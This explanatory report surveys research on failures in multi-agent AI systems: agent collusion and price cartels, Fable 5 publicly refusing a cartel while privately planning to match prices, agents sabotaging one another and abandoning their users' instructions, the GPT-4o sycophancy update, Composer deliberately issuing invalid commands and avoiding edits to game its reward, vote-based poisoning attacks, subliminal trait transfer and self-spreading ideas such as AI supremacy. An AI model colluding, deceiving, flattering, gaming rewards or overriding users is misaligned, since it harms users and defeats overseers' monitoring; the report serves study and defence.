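Suppose agents A, B, C and D each take one of six tickets. In the best allocation, A and B take two minor tickets and earn 6 points each, while C and D take two major ones and earn 9 each, so the team scores 30. Suppose instead that A and B privately agree to take the major tickets, which earn them 8 points each, and falsely tell C and D that the two spare tickets are already taken. C and D settle for the minor tickets and earn 2 points each. The coalition gains 4 points, but the team scores 20, so regret, the shortfall from the best team score, is 10.

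On another day, A and B are careless. Each takes the minor ticket that suits the other and earns 1 point, while C and D earn their usual 9. The team again scores 20 with a regret of 10, although nobody colluded.

Nakamura and colleagues separate the two cases by calculating each agent's shortfall, which is how much more it could have earned by changing only its own choice. Coalition advantage is the average shortfall of the other agents minus that of the coalition. In the example, C or D would have earned 6 points from a spare ticket, and A or B would have earned 5.

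| Outcome | A | B | C | D | Regret | Coalition advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best allocation | 6 | 6 | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B collude | 8 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 10 | 4 − 0 = 4 |
| A and B are careless | 1 | 1 | 9 | 9 | 10 | 0 − 4 = −4 |

*COLOSSEUM* formally defines collusion to include any coalition whose choices reduce the team's performance by more than a set amount, so the definition would cover two agents that were merely careless. Coalition advantage is closer to the ordinary meaning of collusion. But two agents can also gain an advantage by luck, so measuring it requires many runs and a comparison group.

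### What a private channel changed

The main experiment covered 19 models. In the comparison runs, all the agents shared one public channel. In a second set of runs, Nakamura and colleagues also gave two randomly chosen agents a private channel, without hinting that the pair should use it against the team. In a third set, they told the pair to maximise its own combined score.

| Change from the comparison runs | Private channel only | Private channel and instruction |
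|---|---|---|
| Models with any rise in coalition advantage | 11 of 19 | 15 of 19 |
| Models whose collusion rating rose by at least 1 point out of 5 | 2 of 19 | 15 of 19 |

Nakamura and colleagues conclude that most models are prone to collude when they get a private channel. The rise in 11 of the 19 models is weak support for this, because about half would show some rise by chance even if the channel made no difference. In their own statistical tests, coalition advantage rose by an average of 0.31 across all the models, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.52 to 1.19, so the true effect could be zero. The collusion rating rose by 0.51, with an interval from 0.35 to 0.71, which excludes zero.

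The channel therefore reliably affected what agents wrote, but not what they did. The counts in the table seem to suggest the opposite only because they include any rise in advantage, but only rises of at least a full point in message scores.

GPT-4.1 mini may be an exception. Over 50 runs, its coalition advantage rose by 2.18, with an interval from 0.07 to 4.30. Nakamura and colleagues chose it for extra runs because its first results were high, which makes a chance finding more likely.

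Even the higher ratings may not show collusion. In one private message, an agent claimed a task that suited it and suggested that its partner choose a different one to avoid duplication, as a good teammate would. The rating scale also gives 2 points to mild coordination that could be normal cooperation. A private channel gives two agents both secrecy and more room to talk, and the experiment can't separate the effects of the two. Giving the pair an extra public channel would help separate them.

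Among agents instructed to collude, the gap between words and actions is clearer. Pairs running on Kimi K2 made collusive plans but gained little from them. They did no better when they could choose first, and they passed over options that would have helped them. These agents seem to have lacked skill rather than willingness, so a more capable model might carry out the same plan. But without instructions to collude, larger models generally gained less from a private channel than smaller ones did.

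An auditor who reads only messages would flag plans that never harm the team. Messages are also a poor guide to which models do the most damage, since the rise in a model's rating had no clear relationship with the rise in its coalition advantage. But measuring only the team's score would miss some successful collusion. In the hospital test, coalitions that included the provisioner could favour themselves while overall regret stayed between 0.04 and 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1, about the same as for honest teams. An audit therefore needs to examine the messages, the team's score and which agents gained.

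An audit also has to identify which agents are colluding. Nakamura and colleagues knew which agents shared the private channel, but an outside auditor might have to test every pair. A team of six has 15 pairs, and a group of 100 has 4,950. If each test wrongly flagged an honest pair 5 per cent of the time, testing the larger group would produce about 250 false alarms.

### Which coalitions succeeded?

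Coalitions that included the provisioner usually achieved their goals because it controlled supplies that every agent needed, while coalitions of ordinary departments had fewer useful moves and often failed. This suggests that an auditor with limited time should start with agents that control a shared resource.

Telling a pair of agents to maximise their joint score gave them a larger advantage than encouraging them to deceive and manipulate others. When colluders tried to persuade their teammates, the most reliable tactic was to present a poor choice as being in the teammate's interest. Claiming authority or trading favours sometimes backfired because the colluders ended up competing for the same task.

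In the meeting test, colluders falsely announced that a particular agent was away all week. Belief in the claim grew roughly in line with the number of agents making it, but the team's score fell less than this might suggest.

### When agents profit from colluding

In the runs with only a private channel, agents had instructions to help the whole team and little reason to favour one partner. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a game with a stronger incentive to collude. Three to eight agents sold the same product, each trying to maximise its own profit. With a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately and had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by round 3.

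When Anthropic removed every direct channel, the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny through public listings. Anthropic counts this as collusion, but the evidence is weaker because all the sellers had the same costs, so competition would also tend to push them towards one price. A price well above cost would point to collusion, but Anthropic does not report how far above cost the price was.

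Matching prices are even weaker evidence of collusion when the sellers are copies of one model. In another of Anthropic's experiments, 30 agents running on the same model started working on a game at the same time, and 18 of them gave their version of the code the same name.

Agreements between agents can also be hard to classify. Anthropic told three agents to convert the same program, each into a different programming language, without telling them about one another. They often sabotaged each other's work until one side won or they agreed to a truce. Several groups running on Mythos 5 settled the dispute with a performance contest, after which the losers abandoned their users' instructions. One agent had looked for criteria that seemed neutral but would favour its own language. The truce ended the sabotage, but two of the three users didn't get the conversion they had asked for, because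 of an agreement they had no part in.

### Does training make cartels more likely?

Vending-Bench Arena provides some evidence that language-model agents collude. In this simulation, each agent runs its own vending machine at the same location, as Futurism describes, and the agents can message and trade with one another. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that three earlier Claude models formed price cartels, lied about paying refunds and used their control of supplies to dictate a competitor's prices.

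According to Anderson, Anthropic attributed this behaviour to training in business skills and in resisting hostile agents, and the behaviour disappeared once Anthropic left that training out of Claude Opus 4.8. *Anthropic Opus 4.8 Leaps Forward* also reports that the company dropped the training after finding that it had contributed to misbehaviour.

Andon Labs found no cases of the earlier deception or power-seeking in Opus 4.8, but the model still fixed prices, though less often. In one run it accepted a rival's proposal, raised its main drink prices by about 34 per cent and later noted that the collusion had held. It also threatened a price war against sellers that undercut the agreed price.

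The comparison also cannot isolate the effect of the training, because successive models differ in many ways. Opus 4.8 was a worse trader than Opus 4.7, sending roughly thirty times as much money to fraudulent suppliers, so some of the decline in cartels could reflect weaker business skills rather than better conduct. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 also describes it as somewhat more vulnerable than Opus 4.7 to prompt injection, in which hostile text takes over an agent's instructions, though added safeguards close the gap in practice. The commentary *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card* suggests that removing the training probably caused this increased vulnerability. If so, the same training may make agents both harder to exploit and more willing to exploit others. To test Anthropic's explanation, researchers would need two versions of one model that differed only in this training.

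Cartels became more common again with the next model, Claude Fable 5. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that the model formed them in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations. NeuronFeed's *Claude Fable 5 shows increased deception and price-fixing in AI safety tests* gives the figure for Opus 4.8 as 4 of 12. With so few runs, a gap this large would appear about one time in ten even if both models were equally prone to collude. The return of cartels would support Anthropic's explanation only if Fable 5 had received similar training.

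Fable 5 also shows why innocent-looking messages are weak evidence that an agent isn't colluding. NeuronFeed reports that in one case Fable 5 publicly refused to join a cartel while privately planning to match its competitors' prices. An auditor who read only the messages would have recorded the refusal and missed the plan.

### Borrowing tools from cartel enforcement

Idowu and colleagues examine how the tools that governments use against human cartels could apply to AI agents. Experimenters have tried some of these tools, mostly in simulated markets.

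| Human tool | Tested on agents | Proposed without a reported test |
|---|---|---|
| Sanctions | Fines, temporary suspensions and penalties for high prices | Permanent exclusion |
| Leniency for informers | None reported | Immunity for the first agent to report, and rewards for exposing others |
| Monitoring | A model that reads private messages and publishes collusive plans | Random audits |
| Market design | More sellers, different models and unequal access to rivals' prices | Changing agents' identities so that they cannot form lasting partnerships |

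Nakamura and colleagues tested monitoring by telling pairs of agents to collude, then having another copy of the same model read their private channel and post any suspicious plan where the whole team could see it. Over 40 matched runs, average coalition advantage fell from 3.80 to 0.42. The monitor could read everything the pair wrote, which real auditors may not be able to do. It also flagged any private agreement about who would take which task, even if the agreement was harmless, so it might disrupt honest cooperation.

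When every agent could see an accurate record of a colleague's availability, acceptance of false claims about that colleague also fell, from 8 cases in 40 to none. Access to the record protects the team even if the auditor never identifies the colluders.

Leniency has the least supporting evidence. In human cartels, the first member to confess can escape punishment, which gives every member a reason to confess before the others. Idowu and colleagues describe a 2023 proposal by Banerjee that adapts this to pricing agents. A platform promises to top up the revenue of the first seller that cuts its price, but only if the others retaliate by cutting theirs. This makes undercutting safe, so each seller has an incentive to do it first. In theory, prices return to the competitive level and the platform never has to pay.

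Idowu and colleagues point out that an agent may be unaware that it is colluding and so have nothing to confess. Banerjee's rule partly avoids this problem because it rewards a price cut rather than a confession. A more serious risk is that agents could take turns colluding and defecting to collect the payments.

Informers may be useful even without leniency. Some of DeepMind's agents reported cheating with no promise of a reward. Vending-Bench Arena has a tool for reporting unfair behaviour, and Andon Labs found that when Opus 4.8 declined unethical actions, it seemed to do so to avoid the consequences rather than on ethical grounds. The risk of being reported could therefore deter some collusion, although nobody has compared runs with and without the tool.

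Both leniency and sanctions require agents to keep a stable identity. Idowu and colleagues warn that a developer could slightly change a penalised agent and release it under a new name with a clean record. A platform could instead penalise the agent's owner, if it knows who the owner is.

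## An update trained on user feedback that reached every user

Copies of one model can fail together without any contact, because a developer's update changes all of them at once. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, endorse their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. The company withdrew it within days. ChatGPT was mainly a chatbot rather than an agent, but developers can update agents in the same way. Unlike most of the cases so far, this one happened in a public product, which about 500 million people used each week, according to OpenAI's first account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

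### What OpenAI changed and what its tests showed

OpenAI published a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on May 2. In it, the company explains that it finishes training a model with reinforcement learning, using several reward signals to rate the model's responses. The signals measure qualities such as accuracy, safety and whether users like a response, and developers decide how much each one counts.

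The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, along with fresher data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to affirm what a user believes or feels even when the user is wrong.

OpenAI calls this an early assessment and gives no measurements. Testing it would mean training eight versions, one for every combination of the three changes OpenAI names. The fault clearly came from the update, but the evidence does not show how much each part contributed.

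Before the release, results from automated tests of maths, coding and chat generally looked good, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. A small number of users also tried the new version and seemed to like it. Some expert testers, who try each model by hand, said its behaviour felt "slightly off". OpenAI weighed their unease against the users' approval and released the update.

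Accounts differ on whether anyone warned that the update was sycophantic before its release. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, which summarises a New York Times investigation, reports that the team responsible for the chatbot's tone had found the version too sycophantic. By this account, managers approved it anyway because people in the trial came back more often. The difference matters for preventing a repeat, because a new test would fix a gap in testing but would not stop managers from overruling a clear warning.

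The user trial also had a basic weakness, because OpenAI judges such trials partly by the thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes it had just trained the model to earn. If flattery wins votes, a flattering model will do well in both training and the trial.

The release began on April 24 and reached every user the next day. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had concluded that the model was misbehaving. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation, which reduced the problem without retraining. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

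OpenAI then promised to block releases over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even if user trials went well. It said it would add sycophancy tests, sometimes let volunteers try a version early, and announce even subtle updates. It had not announced this update in advance because it expected the change to be minor.

### From individual votes to a shared fault

A thumbs-up records that one person liked one response. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse how training can turn a slight preference into a strong habit. If all agreeing responses earn one reward and all correcting responses earn another, their result simplifies to:

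odds of agreeing after training = odds before × e^(β × gap)

The gap is the extra reward for agreeing, and β measures how strongly training favours high rewards. Suppose people who hold a false belief prefer the agreeing response in 55 per cent of comparisons. A standard reward model converts this into a gap of ln(0.55 ÷ 0.45), or about 0.2. If the model originally agreed with the false belief 30 per cent of the time, this slight preference raises the rate to 54 per cent when β is 5 and 76 per cent when β is 10.

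The same process can also make a model more truthful. If β were 5 and people preferred the agreeing response in only 45 per cent of comparisons, agreement would fall from 30 to about 14 per cent.

Shapira and colleagues tested whether real reward models favour agreement with the user, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each question and scored them with publicly available reward models. Agreeing responses scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions. When the researchers picked the highest-scoring response from larger and larger batches, sycophancy rose on those questions and fell on the others. An update can therefore make a model more honest on average but less honest on particular topics.

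The researchers also conjecture that sycophancy increases when people rate answers to their own questions, because someone with a misconception may like an answer that shares it. ChatGPT users rate answers in their own conversations, but the April update cannot confirm the conjecture because OpenAI changed several things at once.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a more controlled test that Meta ran on its own chatbot. The researchers trained three versions of a model that differed only in the weight given to heart reactions from users, which was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3 in all three. Each version then answered at least a million prompts from real users.

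| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The falling helpfulness score supports OpenAI's explanation that a new signal can weaken an old one. Adding hearts at a weight of 0.3 cut helpfulness's share of the total weight from 70 to 54 per cent, although its own weight stayed the same.

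The farewells arose because users often leave a heart at the end of a conversation. Training on hearts therefore favoured responses that ended the conversation, sometimes before the user had finished. Only about 0.1 per cent of responses receive a heart, so a small minority's reactions changed how the chatbot spoke to everyone. For every 100,000 responses, the version with the highest weight received about 28 more hearts than the baseline, while about 2,100 more responses contained "bye". Most of those farewells therefore went to people who left no heart.

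A fault can also be concentrated in a few conversations. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) reports simulations in which models learned to identify and manipulate susceptible users, even when only 2 per cent of users were susceptible. The models behaved appropriately with everyone else, so a developer who looked only at averages could easily miss the problem.

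### Ten failures, or a thousand

Suppose 1,000 agents each have a 1 per cent chance of failing independently. The expected number of failures is 1,000 × 0.01 = 10, and the standard deviation, which measures the typical distance from that average, is √(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 3. If all 1,000 agents instead receive the same update, which has a 1 per cent chance of being faulty and making them all fail, the expected number is still 10, but the actual number will be either 0 or 1,000.

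| Arrangement | Expected failures | Standard deviation | Chance that none fail | Chance that all fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 independent agents | 10 | 3 | 0.004% | practically zero |
| Ten independent updates, 100 agents each | 10 | 31 | 90% | practically zero |
| Two independent updates, 500 agents each | 10 | 70 | 98% | 0.01% |
| One update for all 1,000 | 10 | 99 | 99% | 1% |

A shared update usually causes no failures, and one correction can repair every agent. But a bad update leaves no sound agents to take over the work or notice the mistake. Suppose two agents check each other, and each fails once in 100 cases. Both fail only once in 10,000 cases if they are independent, but once in 100 if they share the update.

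Even a weak connection between agents makes large failures more likely. The general formula is:

variance = n × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1) × ρ]

Here n is the number of agents, p is each agent's chance of failing, and ρ is the correlation between any two agents' failures. With 1,000 agents, a correlation of only 0.01 raises the standard deviation from about 3 to about 10. So if models from different companies tend to make the same mistakes, using several of them helps less than the number of companies suggests.

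A fault rarely shows up in every conversation. Everyone who used GPT-4o in ChatGPT that weekend had the faulty version, but someone who asked it to convert miles to kilometres might have noticed nothing. If an update raised each agent's failure rate from 1 to 20 per cent, about 200 of 1,000 agents in different conversations would fail, instead of about 10. Each failure might look like an isolated mistake until somebody compared the dates of the failures with the date of the release.

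### Retraining every few hours

OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in the year since its launch. Cursor, which makes a code editor, updates some of its models several times a day.

One of these models, Tab, suggests a programmer's next edit and handles more than 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, illustrate its training with a simple reward: 0.75 for a suggestion the user accepts, −0.25 for one the user rejects, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is:

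0.75 × p − 0.25 × (1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore gets more reward if it makes a suggestion only when the user has at least a 25 per cent chance of accepting it. Cursor needs 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect the data for the next training step. The resulting model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate. Users therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and saw fewer unwanted ones. In this case, learning from users seems to have improved the product for most people.

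Cursor extended the method to Composer, an agent that edits code and runs commands. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) reported that Cursor could release a new version as often as every five hours. Cursor tests each version for serious regressions before it reaches users.

Training still produced two faults. Cursor had been discarding examples in which Composer issued an invalid command, so Composer was not penalized for them. Composer learned to issue such commands deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it did not write. Cursor noticed that Composer was making fewer edits and changed the reward.

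Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to hide in real use, because people trying to finish their work will object. This is convincing for code that doesn't run, but less so for flattery, which many of GPT-4o's users rewarded, or for working code with a security flaw the user hasn't noticed.

Frequent updates would also make a faulty one harder to undo. OpenAI took about two days after the full release to conclude that its update was faulty. At Cursor's fastest pace, a company could release nine more versions in that time, each built on the last and trained on how people responded to it. Going back to the last sound version would discard any improvements made since.

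### Can one user plant a false claim?

GPT-4o's users did not plan to change the model, but a malicious user might. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested whether such a user could change a model through votes alone. Their simulated attacker asked a model to choose at random between a true statement and a false one, then upvoted the false one whenever it appeared. The researchers mixed 200 of these examples with 1,800 ordinary ones and trained the model on all of them.

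One false claim described an invented animal called a wag. Before training, the model chose the false description in 5 per cent of two-option questions. After training, the model chose that description in 51 per cent, or 65 per cent if the attacker had also included the question "What is a wag?" in the prompts.

Ordinary feedback offered little protection against the attack. In a test with false financial news, mixing 100 planted examples with 10,000 ordinary ones led the model to choose the false headline 73 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent before the attack. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the planted examples all push in the same direction, and that ordinary votes do not cancel them because most concern other subjects. The number of planted examples would then matter more than their share of the data, so a large user base would offer less protection than it seems to.

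The effect was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. The invented animal and the false news rarely appeared, and in a preliminary test where half of 10,000 examples were false, only 16 per cent of answers repeated the claim. But when the attacker upvoted insecure code, the model wrote it in 60 per cent of open-ended tasks. The researchers conclude that votes more easily strengthen a model's existing habits than teach it new facts.

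These experiments used small open models without the safeguards a company might apply, so they do not show that one person could alter ChatGPT. Limiting the votes from each account would make the attack harder, though an attacker could open more accounts. Such a limit would have done little about the April update, because sincere approval from many users can produce the same kind of fault.

### Staged release and rollback

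In a staged release, a developer gives an update to a small group first and expands it only if no serious problem appears. With n agents, of which s receive the update first, the expected number of failures is:

p × [s + (1 − d) × (n − s)]

Here p is the chance that the update is faulty, and d is the chance that the first stage reveals the fault. Suppose 50 of 1,000 agents get the update first, p is 1 per cent and d is 80 per cent. Staging then cuts the expected number of agents that fail from 10 to 2.4, and the chance that all 1,000 fail from 1 in 100 to 1 in 500. If d is zero, staging only delays the failures.

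OpenAI's user trial, a first stage, was poor at revealing this fault because it measured approval. The update would probably have passed more stages of the same kind. A useful stage needs to measure something the model was not trained to improve, such as whether it corrects a user's mistake. Results for vulnerable users also need separate attention, because an average can hide harm to 2 per cent of people.

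Some harms take longer to appear than a short trial lasts. OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. To detect such harms, a developer can keep a randomly chosen group on the old version for weeks or months and compare them with users on the new one. This is harder with rapid retraining. Cursor's method works best with data from the newest version, so users kept on an older one would contribute much less to training.

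OpenAI's rollback removed the worst behaviour but may not have removed the cause, because the March version it restored had sycophancy problems of its own, according to The Decoder. Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025) quotes Altman's admission that "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" had made the model too sycophantic. In March, he and other leaders had already received puzzling emails from people who believed ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had, according to The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025).

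Users' approval can also make a model hard to withdraw. OpenAI once withdrew GPT-4o and brought it back after many complaints, according to Telecinco's *OpenAI apaga ChatGPT 4-o, su modelo más polémico* (2026). When the company finally removed it from ChatGPT in February 2026, assistants that other developers had built on the model kept working.

Restoring old weights does not erase what the faulty version wrote. Its answers may remain in documents, emails and an agent's saved notes, where other agents can read them and repeat the mistakes. Training later on the votes from that weekend would also reward the same flattery again. A developer can delete the votes it holds, but it cannot take back answers that another company has already used to train its own model.

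## Traits that pass from model to model through generated data

Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues found that a model trained on another model's answers may pick up that model's faults even if the company training it deletes the answers that show them. They released their experiments in July 2025 and published them in *Nature* in April 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. In the best-known experiment, a model instructed to love owls wrote lists of numbers, and a second model trained on those lists came to prefer owls too. Cloud and colleagues call this subliminal learning.

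### Owls in lists of numbers

The model that writes the data is the teacher, and the model that trains on it is the student. The experiment has five steps:

1. Researchers give a model a trait, usually through a standing instruction to love a certain animal. This is the teacher.
2. The teacher continues thousands of number sequences.
3. A filter discards every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
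4. The researchers train a fresh copy of the original model on the remaining lists, without the instruction.
5. They ask this student about its favourite animal in many different ways.

The student named the owl in more than 60 per cent of its answers, according to EFE's *Los modelos de IA pasan «subliminalmente» rasgos no deseados*. To test whether numbers from any teacher would change a student's preferences, Cloud and colleagues also trained a student on lists from a teacher with no favourite animal. That student named the owl only 12 per cent of the time. Other animals and trees gave similar results, and the effect also appeared when teachers wrote computer code or step-by-step reasoning.

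Harmful behaviour also passed from teacher models to student models in this way. Teachers with harmful tendencies wrote lists of numbers, and the researchers removed those with bad associations, such as 666. Students trained on the remaining numbers still gave answers that encouraged crime and violence. According to Nature Asia, the traits in the study were mostly simple, such as favourite animals, so it is unclear whether a complex habit like colluding with other agents would also pass on.

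The trait transferred mainly when teacher and student came from the same starting model, for example when both were copies of GPT-4.1. The lists therefore probably did not contain an ordinary coded hint about owls, because a different model should have been able to pick that up too.

### Why shared starting weights matter

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about students that start from their teacher's original weights. Let Δ_T be the small change in weights that gave the teacher its trait, and Δ_S the change in the student's weights after one small training step. Then, to first order (ignoring effects much smaller than the changes themselves):

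Δ_S · Δ_T ≥ 0

The dot means multiplying the two changes weight by weight and adding the results. A negative total would mean the student had moved away from the teacher's change. The theorem rules this out for any training inputs, as long as the student imitates the teacher's outputs.

A short calculation shows why. For an input x, let J(x) be a table of how much each output changes when each weight changes slightly. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about J(x)Δ_T. The student takes a gradient step, which adjusts its weights in the direction that shrinks this difference fastest. If the training measures the difference by its square, the step is:

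Δ_S = η × average of J(x)ᵀJ(x)Δ_T

Here η is the step size, and J(x)ᵀ is the same table with rows and columns swapped. It follows that:

Δ_S · Δ_T = η × average of ‖J(x)Δ_T‖²

The right-hand side is an average of squares, so it cannot be negative. It is zero only if the teacher's change has no first-order effect on its outputs for the training inputs.

Suppose a model has two weights and its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. The teacher's weights rise by 0.1 and 0.2, so its output for the input (1, 1) rises by 0.3. A student with the same starting weights takes one training step on that input alone, with learning rate η = 0.1, which raises each of its weights by 0.03. Its output for (0, 1), which was not in its training data, then also rises by 0.03. The teacher's output for that input rose by 0.2, so the student has moved slightly in the same direction. A student with different starting weights has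 a different J(x), and the same lists could push it in an unrelated direction.

Real training departs from the theorem in several ways. The theorem assumes the student takes one step, but real students take many. In the owl experiment, the teacher's weights never changed, because its preference came from an instruction. The student is also trained only on the numbers the teacher wrote, not on the probabilities it gave to every alternative. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) treats this as noise that can obscure the signal. Filtering also makes the remaining answers an unrepresentative sample of the teacher's output.

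The theorem also gives only the direction of the change, not its size, so the effect might be too small to notice. It explains how a trait can pass through unrelated data, but not how often this happens in practice.

### A fragile effect

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) helps explain why an instruction can work like a change in weights. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal activity to shift its behaviour. The researchers found that the instruction to love an animal acted largely like a steering vector, and that the student learned a similar vector. When they removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote its lists, the trait barely transferred. The trait also did not transfer for animals, such as raccoons and frogs, whose vectors could not change the original model's preferences.

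The effect depended heavily on how the researchers trained the student. It appeared when they used LoRA, which saves compute by training a much smaller set of added weights and leaving the original ones unchanged, but it disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also failed to appear with plain gradient descent, the method the theorem describes, although Cloud and colleagues had found that a single step of it was enough to produce the effect in small networks. Another team reported producing the effect with plain gradient descent after adjusting its settings, but Blank and colleagues could not reproduce this.

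Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, also found no transfer when they trained all the weights. With LoRA, transfer was strongest at a medium number of additional weights, and the best number varied by animal. Transfer also depended on the student's standing instructions. One student was trained on a wolf-loving teacher's lists under an instruction that called it ChatGPT. When tested with the same instruction, it named the wolf in 97.9 per cent of answers, compared with 0.9 per cent when the instruction called it Qwen.

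Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is an unstable way to pass on behaviour. This is well supported for the small open models they tested, but the original experiments also used OpenAI's models, which Cloud and colleagues trained through a service that does not disclose its training method. Results conflict even for open models, since Nief and colleagues found no effect in Llama 3.1 and Blank and colleagues found one. A developer therefore cannot use someone else's negative result to rule out the problem in its own model.

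### Hidden biases in conversation

Agents can also influence one another without training, by exchanging messages. *Thought Virus* (Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a hidden bias could spread this way. The researchers used the fact that telling a model to favour a particular three-digit number can make it more likely to name a particular animal. For each of ten animals, they tried all 1,000 such numbers on one model and kept the ten with the strongest effect.

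The researchers then arranged six copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, in a chain. They instructed the first agent to love one of the numbers and spread that love, and gave the other five ordinary instructions. The first agent sent a message to the second, which wrote to the third, and so on. Afterwards, they asked each agent for its favourite animal 200 times. They repeated the conversation 20 times for each number and excluded the fewer than 1 per cent of conversations that mentioned the target animal.

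Talking about any number could change an agent's answers, so the researchers ran the same conversations with randomly chosen numbers as controls. The table shows how many times more often, on average, agents named the target animal after conversations with the ten selected numbers than after the controls.

| Place in the chain | Lion | Chimpanzee | Penguin |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20.2 | 217.3 | 3.4 |
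| Second | 6.3 | 6.7 | 1.8 |
| Third | 5.0 | 3.8 | 1.4 |
| Fourth | 3.3 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| Fifth | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| Sixth | 2.1 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

The bias reached agents that had never been in contact with the first one, but it weakened as it spread. By the sixth agent, the difference from the control was statistically significant for only three of the ten animals.

Large multiples can also describe rare answers. The strongest lion number made the first agent name the lion 1,386 times as often as a model with no prior conversation. An agent can name the lion in at most 100 per cent of its answers, so the rate without a conversation must have been below about 0.07 per cent. The sixth agent's multiple was 9.4, so it named the lion in fewer than 1 in 100 answers.

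The effect on honesty was smaller still. Weckbecker and colleagues selected numbers that made the model more or less accurate on 684 questions about common misconceptions, then passed the numbers along a chain of three agents. The third agent averaged 74.2 per cent with the "truthful" numbers and 73.8 per cent with the "deceitful" ones, a gap of about three questions. Both scores were well below the 78.7 per cent the model achieved without a conversation, so talking about numbers at all lowered accuracy more than the choice of number did. The paper's first version had "viral misalignment" in its title. The version listed for the machine-learning conference ICML, *Thought Virus*, refers instead to "spreading subliminal biases", which describes these results better.

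### Ideas that agents pass on openly

*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studies ideas that agents state openly and persuade one another to adopt. It calls an idea a mind virus if the agents that adopt it then spread it. The ideas ranged from a love of whales to the belief that AI should dominate humans. To find persuasive versions, the researchers had a language model rewrite the text repeatedly and kept the versions that spread best.

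In the first experiment, six agents shared a coding project. One began with instructions to spread an idea and could only send messages. The researchers counted another agent as converted only if its saved memory clearly promoted the idea at the end. The harmless ideas spread in most of the models tested. The idea of AI supremacy spread among agents running on Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and a Qwen model, but not among those running on GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Claude Haiku 4.5. Converted Gemini agents often discussed how to convert or shut out unconverted teammates, though seriously harmful actions were rare.

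The idea spread much less when the first agent could contact only one teammate, which had to pass it on to the others. The second experiment examined this kind of relay. Agents met in pairs, exchanged messages and then lost their memory of the conversation, keeping only their files, so an idea could travel further only if an agent had written it down.

The idea must reach the same threshold to keep spreading as the false proofs in DeepMind's library. In tests where the idea included a request for a specific action, agents that had saved it in their standing instructions converted 55 per cent of the agents they met, so two meetings each would be enough. Agents that had saved it in another file converted only 17 per cent, so they would need about six. Many of those agents never mentioned the idea at their next meeting.

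Beliefs often changed as they spread between agents. One began as a claim about American dominance and ended as advice about the kind of computer system the agents were running on. It continued to spread, but without the original ideology. Versions that told agents to copy the text word for word changed less.

A short warning about self-spreading ideas, added to an agent's standing instructions, stopped nearly all the spread, even when the researchers tried to evolve texts that could overcome it. Some warned agents also persuaded agents that had adopted an idea to remove it from their files. Agents were less likely to pass an idea on when they had a task to do, and they were more suspicious of messages that seemed to come from social media. On a simulated social network, the researchers could not get an idea to spread through posts alone.

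Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that the threat is real but currently limited. But they optimised their texts mainly for two models, and a more determined attacker might do better. More capable models were also not necessarily more resistant. In the second experiment, GPT-5.4 was about as easy to persuade as the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

### Why the two studies differ

Anderson describes openly stated ideas as easy to counter at present and hidden associations as much harder to filter or monitor. This is mainly because a warned agent can recognise a message urging it to adopt and spread a belief, but nothing in a message about a number shows that it concerns lions.

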